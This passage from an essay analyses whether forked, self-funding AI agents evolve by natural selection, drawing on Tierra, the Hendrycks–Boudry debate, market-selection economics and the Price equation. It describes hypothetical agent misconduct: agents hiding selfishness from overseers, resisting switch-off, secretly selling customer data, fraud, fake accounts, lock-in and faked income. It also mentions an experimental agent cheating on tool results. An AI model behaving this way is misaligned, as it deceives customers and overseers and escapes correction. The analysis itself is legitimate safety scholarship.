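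Agents can also take code from other lineages, as those in the Mendel Gödel Machine did. Biologists call this horizontal transmission. Boudry and Friederich argue that as lineages share more of their improvements, their family trees become tangled and natural selection explains less. But they note that horizontal transmission is especially common among single-celled organisms such as bacteria, which certainly evolve. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* makes the same comparison and adds that a language model, unlike a bacterium, might work out which function it lacks and then search for code that provides it.

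When lineages borrow this much code from each other, it can be more useful to track a piece of code than a lineage. If one agent invents a better way of retrying failed invoices and 20 other lineages copy it, the method can spread even if the agent that invented it goes bankrupt.

Agents can also pass on what they learn during their lives. An animal that discovers a good source of food can't pass the discovery on through its genes, but the invoice agent can give its child all its notes on customers' invoice layouts. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, points out that with such inheritance and deliberate design, AI systems don't have to wait for useful random mutations. Agents can pass on harmful experience just as easily. If one of Spore.fun's abused agents had given a child a full copy of its memory, the child could have started out repeating insults.

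Agents can still meet Lewontin's conditions, which do not specify where variation comes from, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. The conditions also do not specify who does the selecting, so wheat and dogs meet them just as wild animals do. A population without breeders can show what selection does when nobody directs it.

### Tierra and Avida

The ecologist Thomas Ray created such a population around 1990 in Tierra, the simulation that Hu and Rong compared with Spore.fun. Tierra started with a single program, 80 instructions long, that could only copy itself. The copies shared one block of memory and took turns using the processor. Tierra occasionally changed bits at random, so some copies differed from their parents. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, mostly the oldest ones and those that made errors.

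Ray gave the programs no task and no scores. A program left more descendants if it made more copies before the reaper reached it, so programs competed for memory and processor time. Short programs often had the advantage because they took less time to copy.

Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying themselves and survived by running their neighbours' copying code. These parasites could not live without hosts, so they became rarer when their hosts did. Some hosts evolved defences, and others evolved into hyperparasites, which captured the processor time of any parasite that ran their code. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, lists deception and arms races among Tierra's other behaviours, and nobody had designed or wanted any of them.

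Tierra eventually stalled. Mutations continued, but they mostly produced shorter or rearranged versions of existing strategies. One likely reason is that its world was so simple. Processor time and memory were the only resources, and programs interacted only with other programs that copied themselves.

Avida, a simulation started in 1993, can give a program extra processor time for performing calculations. When researchers rewarded simple logical operations, the programs evolved the ability to perform complicated ones. The researchers chose which calculations to reward but not how the programs should do them. Selection in Avida therefore falls between natural selection and breeding, much like selection by an investor who rewards profit and does not care how an agent makes it.

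Unlike Tierra's programs, which got processor time for free, self-maintaining agents have to buy it with money that comes, directly or indirectly, from people. An agent that did nothing but copy itself would soon run out of money. The dispute about AI and natural selection is largely about how much control this dependence gives people.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies, and between countries, may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, even though people nominally make the decisions. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are right, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

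Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps an agent spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense, even though it doesn't understand what it is doing. The definition is so broad that it could cover any labour-saving machine, since Hendrycks also counts an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person unemployed.

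Two copies of an agent can illustrate the argument. One is told never to break the law, and the other is told not to get caught breaking it. They behave alike most of the time, but the second can do everything the first can and can also commit profitable crimes that are unlikely to be discovered. Hendrycks expects companies to adopt the agents that get the best results and their rivals to copy them, which would gradually make agents with weak constraints more common. A developer who builds a scrupulous agent would not prevent this, because other developers would build agents that outcompete it.

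Other traits could spread in the same way. Customers keep useful agents, but they also keep agents that only appear useful. A company is also more likely to switch off an agent that is easy to switch off than one that has become part of its daily operations.

This could happen quickly, because the number of generations matters more than the number of years. With a new generation every 30 days, invoice agents would go through about 300 generations in the roughly 25 years of one human generation.

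Hendrycks also considers the objection that people decide which AI systems to copy, which would make this artificial selection. He replies that people in a competitive market have much less choice than they seem to. A manager who picks the most competitive agent because the company would otherwise lose business is doing what competition requires. Hendrycks concludes that such a choice "is easily interpreted as natural selection" and drops the distinction.

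Hendrycks adds that anyone who expects weak selection has to argue that AI systems will adapt slowly, that there won't be many different ones, and that they won't compete much. At least the first two claims seem unlikely to hold for forks of public code, which are easy to make and change. Competition among self-maintaining agents is harder to judge while so few of them have paying customers.

### Boudry and Friederich's reply

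Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which some inherited types multiply faster than others, including dog breeding. The evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from narrower cases, in which nobody guides the process. Showing that AI meets the broad definition therefore doesn't show that it will become selfish.

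To make the difference precise, Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, which places a population on several scales instead of classing it as either evolving by natural selection or not. Clear cases, such as wild animals, are at one end and marginal cases are at the other. Boudry and Friederich discuss some of Godfrey-Smith's scales and add others. The table applies five of these scales to Tierra, pedigree dogs and forked agents.

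| Scale | Tierra | Pedigree dogs | Forked agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| How accurate is copying? | nearly exact | accurate, but mixes two parents | exact unless something edits the copy |
| Where do new traits come from? | random changes | random changes and planned crosses | mostly deliberate edits |
| Do traits pass between lineages? | a little | when breeders cross them | often, if the code is public |
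| What does success depend on? | mostly inherited traits | traits that breeders like | code, but also fame, funding and luck |
| Who decides which ones reproduce? | nobody | breeders | investors, customers and sometimes the agents |

Another of Godfrey-Smith's scales is how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes usually have small effects. A small change can break code, as it did in many of the Darwin Gödel Machine's child agents.

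Boudry and Friederich consider the last row of the table the most important. People can direct evolution by designing variants or by choosing among them, and choosing has the greater effect. Many dogs are gentle because breeders killed aggressive ones or kept them from mating.

The usual test of domestication is whether people control an animal's reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domestication makes anything safe. Some people breed fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal AI systems while fully controlling their reproduction.

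In their view, existing AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. GPT-5 exists because a company decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild. This describes language models well, but it fits self-maintaining agents less well. StorJ would have decided for itself when to have a child, and an automaton with enough money can do the same. Such an agent still relies on people for resources, but they don't control when it reproduces.

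Boudry and Friederich also dispute that market competition makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, under strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because people use it for many purposes and its inner workings are obscure.

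In the airline example, passengers' preferences made flying safer because passengers had the information to act on them. Plane crashes are widely reported, and investigators can identify the airline. But if an invoice agent secretly sold its customers' supplier lists, the customers might never know, and a fork with no known owner could be difficult to sue.

Finally, Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness until nobody can stop it. They reply that this is close to circular, because the AI must already be selfish to want to hide its selfishness. That is a fair answer if hiding requires a motive, but the agent that cheated in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on invented tool results needed no motive, and selection by score would still have favoured it.

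Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that dangerous selfishness is to be expected if AI systems "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing for computers and money over many generations. They add that even then, highly intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

### The exchange in PNAS

Two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, addressed the question in *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control. This distinction closely resembles the one between domesticated and feral, but Müller and colleagues think AI is much closer to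 the dangerous, feral side than Boudry and Friederich do.

Critics object to the comparison with domestic animals. They argue that farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect whether the farmer can control the cow, whereas people select AI for intelligence, which narrows the intelligence gap that makes control possible. They add that selection happens more than once. A company may favour obedient models, but users then modify them, and social media platforms may favour versions that hold people's attention or get past filters.

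The objection most relevant to forks is that many people do the selecting. When anyone can download and alter an agent, there is no central breeder, and hobbyists, customers and competitors all influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

Boudry replied in May 2026 in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* and at greater length in the essay on brooms, then condensed the argument into a letter that PNAS published in July. Boudry's central point is that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people making their own decisions, often without any long-term aim, produced the medieval varieties of wheat and the breeds of dog, and the results were still domesticated. If anything, Boudry argues, having many breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish,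 because people with different tastes push them in different directions.

Boudry gives a similar answer about people who want harmful traits. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and the harm came from the companies' pursuit of profit. Saying that the cigarettes manipulated smokers in order to multiply would add nothing to this explanation. Programmers have also been making chess computers more intelligent for decades without making them harder to control.

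The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine. Müller and colleagues treat it as a sign that AI research is moving towards ecosystem scenarios, since the system explores many lines of descent without a fixed plan. Boudry considers it breeding because researchers chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. Boudry seems right about the experiment itself, since its agents could not obtain money or computers and had no way to reproduce outside it.

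The argument about many breeders is a strong reply to the claim that having many breeders is enough to turn breeding into ecology. But its more reassuring part, that different tastes will push agents in different directions, holds only if the breeders want different things. Dog owners have wanted hunters, guards and companions, whereas a thousand investors who all want the highest return would in effect select for the same trait, as a single wealthy breeder would.

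In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) do not address the point about many breeders, but they argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic fault. If an invoice agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 invoices, for example, a test on 1,000 invoices has less than a 10% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 invoices, which is 500 days of work at 60 a day.

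Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. These systems had not evolved the ability, but Müller and colleagues argue that having it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Because the possible harm includes the collapse of human society, they want regulation before there is scientific certainty. According to the HUN-REN Centre, they recommend that people keep centralised, absolute and complete control over the reproduction of AI.

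Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders have always judged animals and plants by outward traits, and for thousands of years did so without knowing about genes. That is true, but it does not show that the method is safe. Boudry and Friederich mention that breeding sometimes reactivated dormant genes in potatoes and made them poisonous. A breeder can throw away a poisonous variety, but a faulty agent is much harder to recall once strangers have copies of its code.

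In the same essay, Boudry explains why apparent deception by a language model is different from deception in nature. A moth whose wings mislead birds leaves more offspring as a result. For a deployed language model, "nothing about its future propagation depends on how successfully it 'deceives' anyone". Boudry's reassurance about chatbots doesn't extend to a population of self-maintaining agents, which live on what they earn. If the invoice agent persuades customers that its work is better than it is, it earns more and can pay for more children. An agent that misleads investors may get the money for a child at once.

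Even so, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, so the disagreement is mainly about how close such a situation is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can do little with the distinction between breeder and ecosystem unless someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing whether the whole system around a model can evolve, as well as testing what the model can do. A population of investor-funded forks would be a hard case for any such threshold.

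### An investor who looks only at profit

Suppose an investor has $120 to fund a child of one of three invoice agents and will receive half of the child's surplus. The original works as before. The reliable fork no longer fails but pays more for its model. The other fork secretly sells its customers' supplier lists, which adds $3 a day to its surplus.

| Agent | Surplus a day | Investor's share a day | Days until the investor has the $120 back |
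|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $8.00 | $4.00 | 30 |
| Reliable fork | $6.40 | $3.20 | 38 |
| Fork that sells customers' data | $11.00 | $5.50 | 22 |

The investor compares the surpluses, does not ask where they come from, and funds the fork that sells data.

For Hendrycks this is natural selection, because the investor's decision follows from the competition, and an investor who chose differently would have less money to invest next time. For Boudry it is breeding, because a person who wants profit decides which agent reproduces, even if the result is bad, as with the tobacco companies. For Müller and colleagues the answer depends on the surroundings. An investor with sole control over the funding would be a breeder, but the population looks more like an ecosystem if the code is public and many investors and customers affect which forks spread.

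There is a good case for calling this breeding. A racing stable owner who breeds from whichever horses win is still a breeder, even without knowing what makes them fast. Boudry and Friederich recall that *On the Origin of Species* begins with "methodical" selection, in which breeders have a goal in mind, and then turns to "unconscious" selection, in which people favour certain animals and change the breed without meaning to. The investor's role fits unconscious selection well.

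The investor can also intervene, unlike nature. If a newspaper reveals that a fork sells customers' data, the investor can stop funding it that day or start asking every agent how it makes money. Selecting for profit partly reflects what people want, because most of the profit comes from customers who chose to pay for a service. Ignoring how an agent makes money is a human decision, and calling the outcome natural selection could let the investor avoid responsibility for it.

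The case against calling this breeding is that a self-maintaining agent uses its profits to survive and reproduce, so an investor who selects for profit is selecting for the same trait that blind selection would favour. Boudry and Friederich expect domesticated AI to stay unselfish as long as people's criteria are unrelated or opposed to those of blind selection, and they include profit incentives among such criteria. That makes sense for a chatbot, which doesn't live on its maker's profits, but not for an agent that depends on its own profits.

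Removing the investor tests whether this is natural selection or breeding. Each agent then has to save $240 before it can afford its first child. The fork that sells data would do so in 22 days, the original in 30 and the reliable fork in 38, the same numbers as in the table. The investor therefore makes all three lineages grow faster but does not change which one wins. Dog breeders do change the outcome, since many of their breeds would do badly without people. Owners of racing stables do too, because winning prize money does not help a horse survive in the wild.

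Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing this case. They say its rule captures how agents, or the people behind them, try out different instructions, drop the ones that do badly and copy the ones that do well. In the market that charged for text, the successful prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation". Anyone who read these prompts could have guessed that the arithmetic would suffer, but they spread because the rule selected only for profit. Length and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across all the agents in the experiment, so selection against length also lowered accuracy.

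The experiment also gives some support to the other side. Its agents became useless, but not aggressive or power-seeking. They were solving arithmetic problems and had no way to interfere with each other, so such traits could not have helped them. In the market with fines for mistakes, selection on profit produced accurate agents, even though it still ignored how they earned that profit. Selection on profit can therefore have good results when bad work costs the agent money.

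Much of the disagreement comes from treating control over reproduction and the choice of traits as the same thing. The investor can refuse to pay for a child, and in that respect is a breeder. But knowing that a person paid for the child does little to help predict which traits will spread. It is more useful to study what earns money in that market and what agents can do without being penalised, as a biologist would study a wild population. Hendrycks's description is therefore more useful for predicting what the agents will become.

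An investor can become a breeder in the fuller sense by inspecting each agent and refusing to fund the one that sells data. In this example, the investor loses $1.50 a day in income for every child it funds and also pays for the inspection. Refusing works only on agents that need the money, and the fork that sells data can pay for its first child after 22 days even if every investor turns it down.

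## Does the market favour the better agent?

Investors who fund the most profitable agent are relying on competition to separate good agents from bad ones. Economists have debated since 1950 when competition does this, and several of the conditions they have proposed may not hold in a market for forked agents.

### Survival without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, set out to explain business behaviour without assuming that owners can work out the most profitable course, which nobody can do when the future is uncertain. The market keeps firms that make a profit and removes those that make losses, whatever reasoning led to the result. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon the only travellers still moving are those who happened to pick it, though an observer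 might credit them with foresight.

To survive, a competitor only has to be better than its actual rivals. Alchian compares this to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. The invoice agent's rivals include the customer's own chatbot, so even the best of a hundred forks may not make a profit.

Long survival is weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians toss coins in pairs, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if their heirs took over, a dozen or so would be playing after a thousand years. We can therefore infer little from the fact that a firm has lasted a hundred years unless we know how many firms started when it did. The same is true of an agent that has run for a year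 while thousands of other forks failed.

Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in a 1953 essay, arguing that firms behave as if they had calculated how to maximise their returns. He compared them to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he knew the mathematics of moving balls, because otherwise he would not be an expert. Friedman argued that firms may act from habit or chance, but those whose behaviour happens to maximise returns gain the resources to expand, and the others shrink.

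Friedman acknowledged that a losing business can continue if somebody adds resources from outside. That exception covers much of the history of self-maintaining agents, including OpenLife's daily allowances and Truth Terminal's grant.

### Routines and time

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in a doctoral dissertation finished in 1964. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls that simple models of an evolving industry showed that the conclusion depended on assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

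Selection works only if behaviour lasts. A firm that sets its prices at random may earn enough to expand this year and then choose a bad price next year, so its growth will not have spread a good pricing method. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, therefore built their theory around routines, the things a firm does repeatedly and largely automatically.

In one way, an agent's code and prompts are better routines than a company's habits, because a computer can copy them exactly. But an agent that edits itself may have little in common with the version that earned last year's profits. A supplier can also change the language model an agent runs on while the agent's own files stay the same.

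Selection also needs time. If model suppliers change their products or prices every four months, a lineage that produces a new generation every 30 days gets only about four generations between changes.

Sometimes the successful agents themselves change the conditions. Winter and Nelson noticed that the most profitable routine in one market may not be the most profitable in another. Suppose a fork of the invoice agent runs its own model on a larger server, which costs $10 a day plus 8 cents an invoice, while the original pays $2.60 a day plus about 22 cents an invoice.

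| Invoices a day | Original's surplus | Fork's surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | $8.00 | $9.20 |
| 40 | $4.47 | $2.80 |

The fork does better at first and has more children. If those children have to share the same customers, each handles fewer invoices and the original becomes the more profitable design. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reports its authors' own result in which comparable changes in prices let inefficient firms drive out efficient ones.

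They also describe an objection by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, who showed that maximising profit for the owners can bankrupt a firm. Owners profit most by withdrawing everything above a certain reserve, but a run of losses will eventually exhaust any fixed reserve. An owner who always leaves $200 in the invoice agent's wallet will lose the agent the first time it goes 77 days without a customer. An agent that kept all its earnings could survive a much longer gap, but its owner would receive nothing in the meantime.

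### Who ends up with the wealth?

The most exact results concern traders in financial markets. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives an example in which one of two events, A or B, happens in each period. Traders can buy one security that pays out after A and another that pays out after B. Each trader saves a share β of its wealth and divides the savings between the two securities according to how likely it thinks each event is.

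If trader 1 thinks A has probability p₁ and trader 2 thinks it has probability p₂, the ratio of trader 1's wealth to trader 2's is multiplied each period by

(β₁/β₂) × (p₁/p₂) after A, or (β₁/β₂) × (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂) after B

Suppose the true probability of A is 60%. Trader 1 knows this, trader 2 thinks it is 50%, and both save the same share. The ratio of trader 1's wealth to trader 2's rises by a fifth after A and falls by a fifth after B. Since A is more common, the ratio grows by about 2% a period in the long run. If trader 1 starts with 1% of the wealth, catching up with trader 2 takes about 228 periods at that rate.

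Blume and Easley combine saving and accuracy in a survival index:

s = ln β − I, where I = p ln(p/pᵢ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − pᵢ))

Here p is the true probability of A and pᵢ is the trader's estimate. The term I measures the trader's error and is zero if the estimate is right. If one trader has a higher index than all the others, that trader's share of the wealth approaches 100%.

Trader 2's error is 0.020. If trader 1 saves 95% of its wealth each period and trader 2 saves 98%, their indices are −0.051 and −0.040, so trader 2 wins despite its error. For an agent, saving means keeping money in the business. An owner who takes too much money out of a better agent can let a worse one overtake it.

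Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that among equally patient traders who choose how much to save, those who make accurate predictions end up most prosperous. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to any allocation in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing. In such an economy, only patience and beliefs determine who survives, as long as total resources stay within fixed limits. Attitudes to risk can also matter if resources keep growing, as they might in a young market for agents.

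A market can become less accurate as it selects the most accurate trader. In Blume and Easley's example, prices reflect the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose two equally rich traders put the chance of A at 50% and 70% when the truth is 60%. Their errors cancel, so the market price is right. But the trader who believes 50% has a slightly smaller error by the formula above and eventually takes nearly all the wealth, which moves the price to 50%. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes this point about existing models of market selection and proposes a model in which some traders learn from the market consensus. Similarly, if investors all move to one fork, they could lose the benefit of having several forks with different faults.

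### When nobody can bet against a mistake

These theorems assume complete markets, in which traders can buy and sell a claim on every possible outcome. In such a market, a trader who knows that another is too optimistic can bet against them. If the claim needed for that bet isn't available, the mistaken trader may win.

Blume and Easley construct an example with only one asset for sale, which doubles the money invested in it each period. One buyer knows this, and the other believes that the asset triples the money. The two are equally patient, but their preferences make them save more when they expect higher returns. The well-informed buyer saves a quarter of its wealth, and the optimist saves three-eighths. Both earn the same return, so the optimist's wealth grows by half relative to the other buyer's each period. If they start with equal wealth, the well-informed buyer has only 2.5% of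 their combined wealth after nine periods.

The well-informed buyer makes no mistake and just prefers to spend more now. But with a second asset that paid out only when the optimist was wrong, the well-informed buyer could profit from the optimist's error.

A market in agents is probably very incomplete. An investor who thinks a small agent's new token is overpriced can often only refuse to buy it. Optimists therefore decide which untested forks get money, as they did when Spore.fun's first children appeared.

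### Why reckless agents top the rankings

Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer and colleagues argued in two papers, from 1990 and 1991, that badly informed investors can survive even among well-informed ones. They studied "noise traders", who act on worthless information but may earn a higher expected return because they take more risk. In the first paper they fixed the number of noise traders, so they could not test whether such traders survive. In the second they found that overconfident traders could take a growing share of the wealth as a group, even though any one of them would almost certainly fall behind eventually.

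Blume and Easley object that prices in the second paper came from outside the model, so other traders could not profit from the overconfident ones' mistakes. They also object that the result relied on an infinite number of traders, some of whom would always be lucky. In their simpler model with a finite number of traders, each noise trader's share shrinks towards zero, as does the noise traders' combined share.

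The objection about infinity is right in the long run, but it can take years to matter. Suppose 1,000 copies of a reckless agent each have an even chance of gaining 60% or losing half their money every month, while a cautious agent gains 2% every month. A reckless copy's expected gain is 5% a month, but one good month and one bad month together turn $100 into $80.

After two years, the typical reckless copy has lost 93% of its money, while the cautious agent has gained 61%. But about 150 of the 1,000 reckless copies are ahead of the cautious agent, and the luckiest has probably multiplied its money more than 200 times. Together, the reckless copies have about three times their original money, most of it held by around 30 of them. If those copies keep playing, they will eventually lose nearly everything too. A ranking by return after two years would put reckless copies in all the top places,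 and forks of the winners would be just as reckless but no more likely to be lucky than any other reckless copy.

### The 800-month test

Ordinary ups and downs are enough to hide a real difference between two agents. Suppose one returns 1 percentage point a month more than the other on average, and each agent's monthly return varies independently with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between their returns then has a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14.1 points. After n months, the standard error of the average difference is 14.1/√n. The real gap of 1 point is twice the standard error when

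√n = 2 × 14.1, so n ≈ 800

That is almost 67 years. The table shows how often the worse agent would have the higher average return if returns follow a bell curve.

| Months of results | Chance that the worse agent looks better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 12 | 40% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 120 | 22% |
| 800 | 2% |

Comparing more agents makes the best result more misleading. Among 100 equally good agents whose returns vary by the same amount, the one with the best results over a year will, on average, have a measured return about 7 points a month above its true return. This is seven times the real difference the investor in the example is looking for.

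The comparison takes less time if the same events affect both agents. The returns of two forks that trade the same cryptocurrencies might have a correlation of 0.9, which would reduce the 800 months to 80. That is still more than six years, whereas the SushiSwap depositors moved most of their money within weeks.

### Thousands of small jobs

An agent that does small paid jobs produces evidence much faster. Suppose customers accept 90% of one agent's invoices and 89% of another's. The difference is again 1 percentage point, but each invoice is now a separate test. The number of invoices each agent must handle before the gap reaches two standard errors is

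n = 4 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.11) / 0.01² ≈ 7,500

At 60 a day, this takes about four months. At 2,000 a day, it takes less than four days.

The calculation assumes that each invoice succeeds or fails independently. If all 60 invoices each day came from one customer and had the same layout, an agent might get them all right or all wrong. The investor would then need 7,500 days, or more than 20 years, to collect 7,500 independent results. An agent with many unrelated customers therefore gives investors better evidence than an equally busy agent with one large customer.

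Thousands of small successes can also hide the risk of a rare large loss. The invoice agent makes about 13 cents on each invoice. Suppose that once in 10,000 invoices it makes an error and has to pay a customer $2,000. These errors cost an average of 20 cents an invoice, so the agent loses money on average. But it has a 70% chance of getting through its first 60 days without one, and an investor who saw only those accounts would see a steady profit of $8 a day.

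### Profit without value

Even perfectly measured profit shows only how much money an agent keeps. An agent can keep more by serving its customers better or by taking money from someone without giving anything useful in return. The table shows four ways the invoice agent could do the second.

| Method | What the agent does | Daily surplus | Days until its first child |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | works honestly | $8.00 | 30 |
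| Fraud | delivers failed spreadsheets instead of redoing them | $9.40 | 26 |
| Pushing costs onto others | opens false accounts to get free trials of the text-recognition software | $11.35 | 22 |
| Lock-in | makes its customer notes hard to transfer, then charges 50 cents an invoice | $14.00 | 18 |
| Hype | sells $240 of tokens on the promise of future growth | $8.00 | 0 |

The surplus figures hold only if no customers leave. Customers may leave after they discover the fraud, so competition could correct it. The free trials give them no such reason to leave, because the software company bears the cost and customers might even get a lower price. Customers who discover the lock-in may still stay if moving would cost them more than the extra 10 cents.

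The theorems about accurate traders concern who ends up with the money, so they do not rule out success by such methods. A trader can forecast prices perfectly and become rich at other traders' expense without producing anything they want.

An agent's profit can also be lower than the value the agent provides, for example when it pays for improvements that forks copy for free. Investors who compare only profits would then move their money to the forks.

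### Which accounts can investors trust?

Profit is most informative about an agent's quality when the agent does many independent jobs, customers can quickly check the results and easily switch to a competitor, and the agent pays for the damage it causes. Fixing software that comes with good tests meets most of these conditions. So does processing invoices if customers check the spreadsheets against the scans, but customers who hire an agent to save time may not check many.

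Trading returns are poor evidence of an agent's quality because they vary so much, and a token's price is even worse evidence of an agent's work. Advice on long-term decisions is also hard to judge, since customers may not find out for years whether it was good.

Payments to Maxwell's StorJ would have been better evidence of reliable storage from some customers than from others. A customer who downloads files every day soon notices if any are missing, but one who stores family photographs for ten years might find out only at the end that StorJ lost them in the first month. Both pay the same price, so their payments would look the same in StorJ's accounts.

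Investors would learn more from repeat purchases and refunds than from total income, if the customers are real. An agent or its owner can fake the income from 60 invoices by passing the same $24 through extra wallets every day, paying little more than the transfer fees.

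## What changes when agents design their successors?

Investors who compare accounts choose among existing agents. An agent that writes its successor's code helps determine which agents investors can choose from next. A population of such agents can therefore change in ways that nobody selected, and biologists have an equation that separates this kind of change from the effect of selection.

### The Price equation

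George Price worked out the equation in London around 1970, while re-deriving William Hamilton's theory of why animals help their relatives. For any trait z, such as the fee an agent charges, the population's average changes over one generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here w is an agent's fitness, meaning the number of instances it leaves in the next generation (including itself if it is still running), and w̄ is the average fitness. The first term measures selection. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more instances, and negative if they leave fewer. The second term measures how the trait changes during copying. Δz is a successor's trait value minus its parent's, and E is an average over all the parents.

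For example, two forks of a currency-exchange agent have 100 instances each. One charges a 1% fee and has a fitness of 1.2, while the other charges 3% and has a fitness of 0.8. If every copy is exact, the next generation has 120 instances of the cheap fork and 80 of the expensive one, so the average fee falls from 2% to 1.8%. The equation gives the same result, because the average fitness is 1 and the covariance is −0.2.

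If every agent now writes a new version of itself that charges 0.3 percentage points more, the second term is +0.3. The average fee rises to 2.1%, even though the market favoured the cheaper fork.

Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral market, where accuracy rose without any selection, came close to isolating the second term.

### Fisher's theorem

The trait z can also be fitness itself. If every copy is exact and conditions stay the same, a successor is as fit as its parent, so the second term is zero. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which leaves

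Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

This is a simple form of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Variance cannot be negative, so average fitness cannot fall. In the example, the variance is 0.04, and average fitness rises from 1 to 1.04. It keeps rising, more and more slowly, until the cheap fork has almost the whole market and little variance remains.

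The guarantee no longer holds once copies differ from their parents. If each redesign lowers an agent's fitness by 0.05, the average falls from 1 to 0.99, even though selection still adds 0.04. If each redesign raises fitness by 0.05, the average rises to 1.09, and 0.05 of the 0.09 gain comes from design.

### Random changes and designed ones

Mathematicians had modelled evolving programs long before agents could write their own code. Chaitin (2010), in *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity*, studied a single program that changes at random and reaches ever higher fitness. In two versions of the model, Chaitin proved that evolution will occur and calculated how fast it happens.

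Random change favours programs that tolerate it. If a program has a fitness of 2.0 but half of its altered copies fail, the number of working copies stays the same each generation. A program with a fitness of 1.5 that loses only a tenth of its copies multiplies by 1.35 each generation and outgrows the first. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". An agent that tests its designs before launching them can avoid much of this loss.

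Design can also be much faster. Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three kinds of evolution after a change in the environment. Its agents choose between two actions, each of which works in only one of two conditions. A lineage that always chose the same action would die out the first time it failed, so the fastest-growing lineage divides its instances between the actions in proportion to how likely the conditions are. The probability of the first condition then rises from 40% to 60%, when only one agent in 10,000 has the new best behaviour. The table shows how long the population takes to eliminate 99% of the resulting loss of growth.

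| Kind of evolution | How the other agents adapt | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | they don't, and the rare better agents outgrow them | 145 |
| Lamarckian | they learn a tenth of the remaining difference in each generation and pass it on | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | they also design a variant that closes up to half of the remaining difference | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | they design ten variants and keep the best | 3.9 |

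Part of this advantage comes from the model's assumption that every variant moves in the right direction. Real redesigns can be much worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, produced many child agents that were broken.

Lo and Zhao also worked out that if the test that compares the variants has the wrong target, the agents approach the wrong behaviour as fast as they would the right one, and trying more variants only gets them there sooner. Selection by real results eventually corrects the population, but it can take far longer. If the test aims at 50% when the best behaviour is 60%, the agents get most of the way to the wrong target in about six generations. The one agent in 10,000 that behaves correctly then grows only 2% faster than the rest, so its descendants need about 450 generations, or 37 years at 30 days a generation, to become the majority.

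### Harris's tree of programs

In April 2026 Kenneth Harris published a more general model, in which a new design is not necessarily an improvement. The population begins with one program. Each program designs one or more successors, which design their own, so the possible programs form a tree. Harris assumes that lineages only move outwards along its branches, whereas a random mutation can reverse an earlier one.

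People do not control the design step. They control only the fitness function, which determines how much computing power each program gets for its successors. The amount running program m in the next generation is

y_m(t + 1) = Σ Q_mn × f_n × y_n(t)

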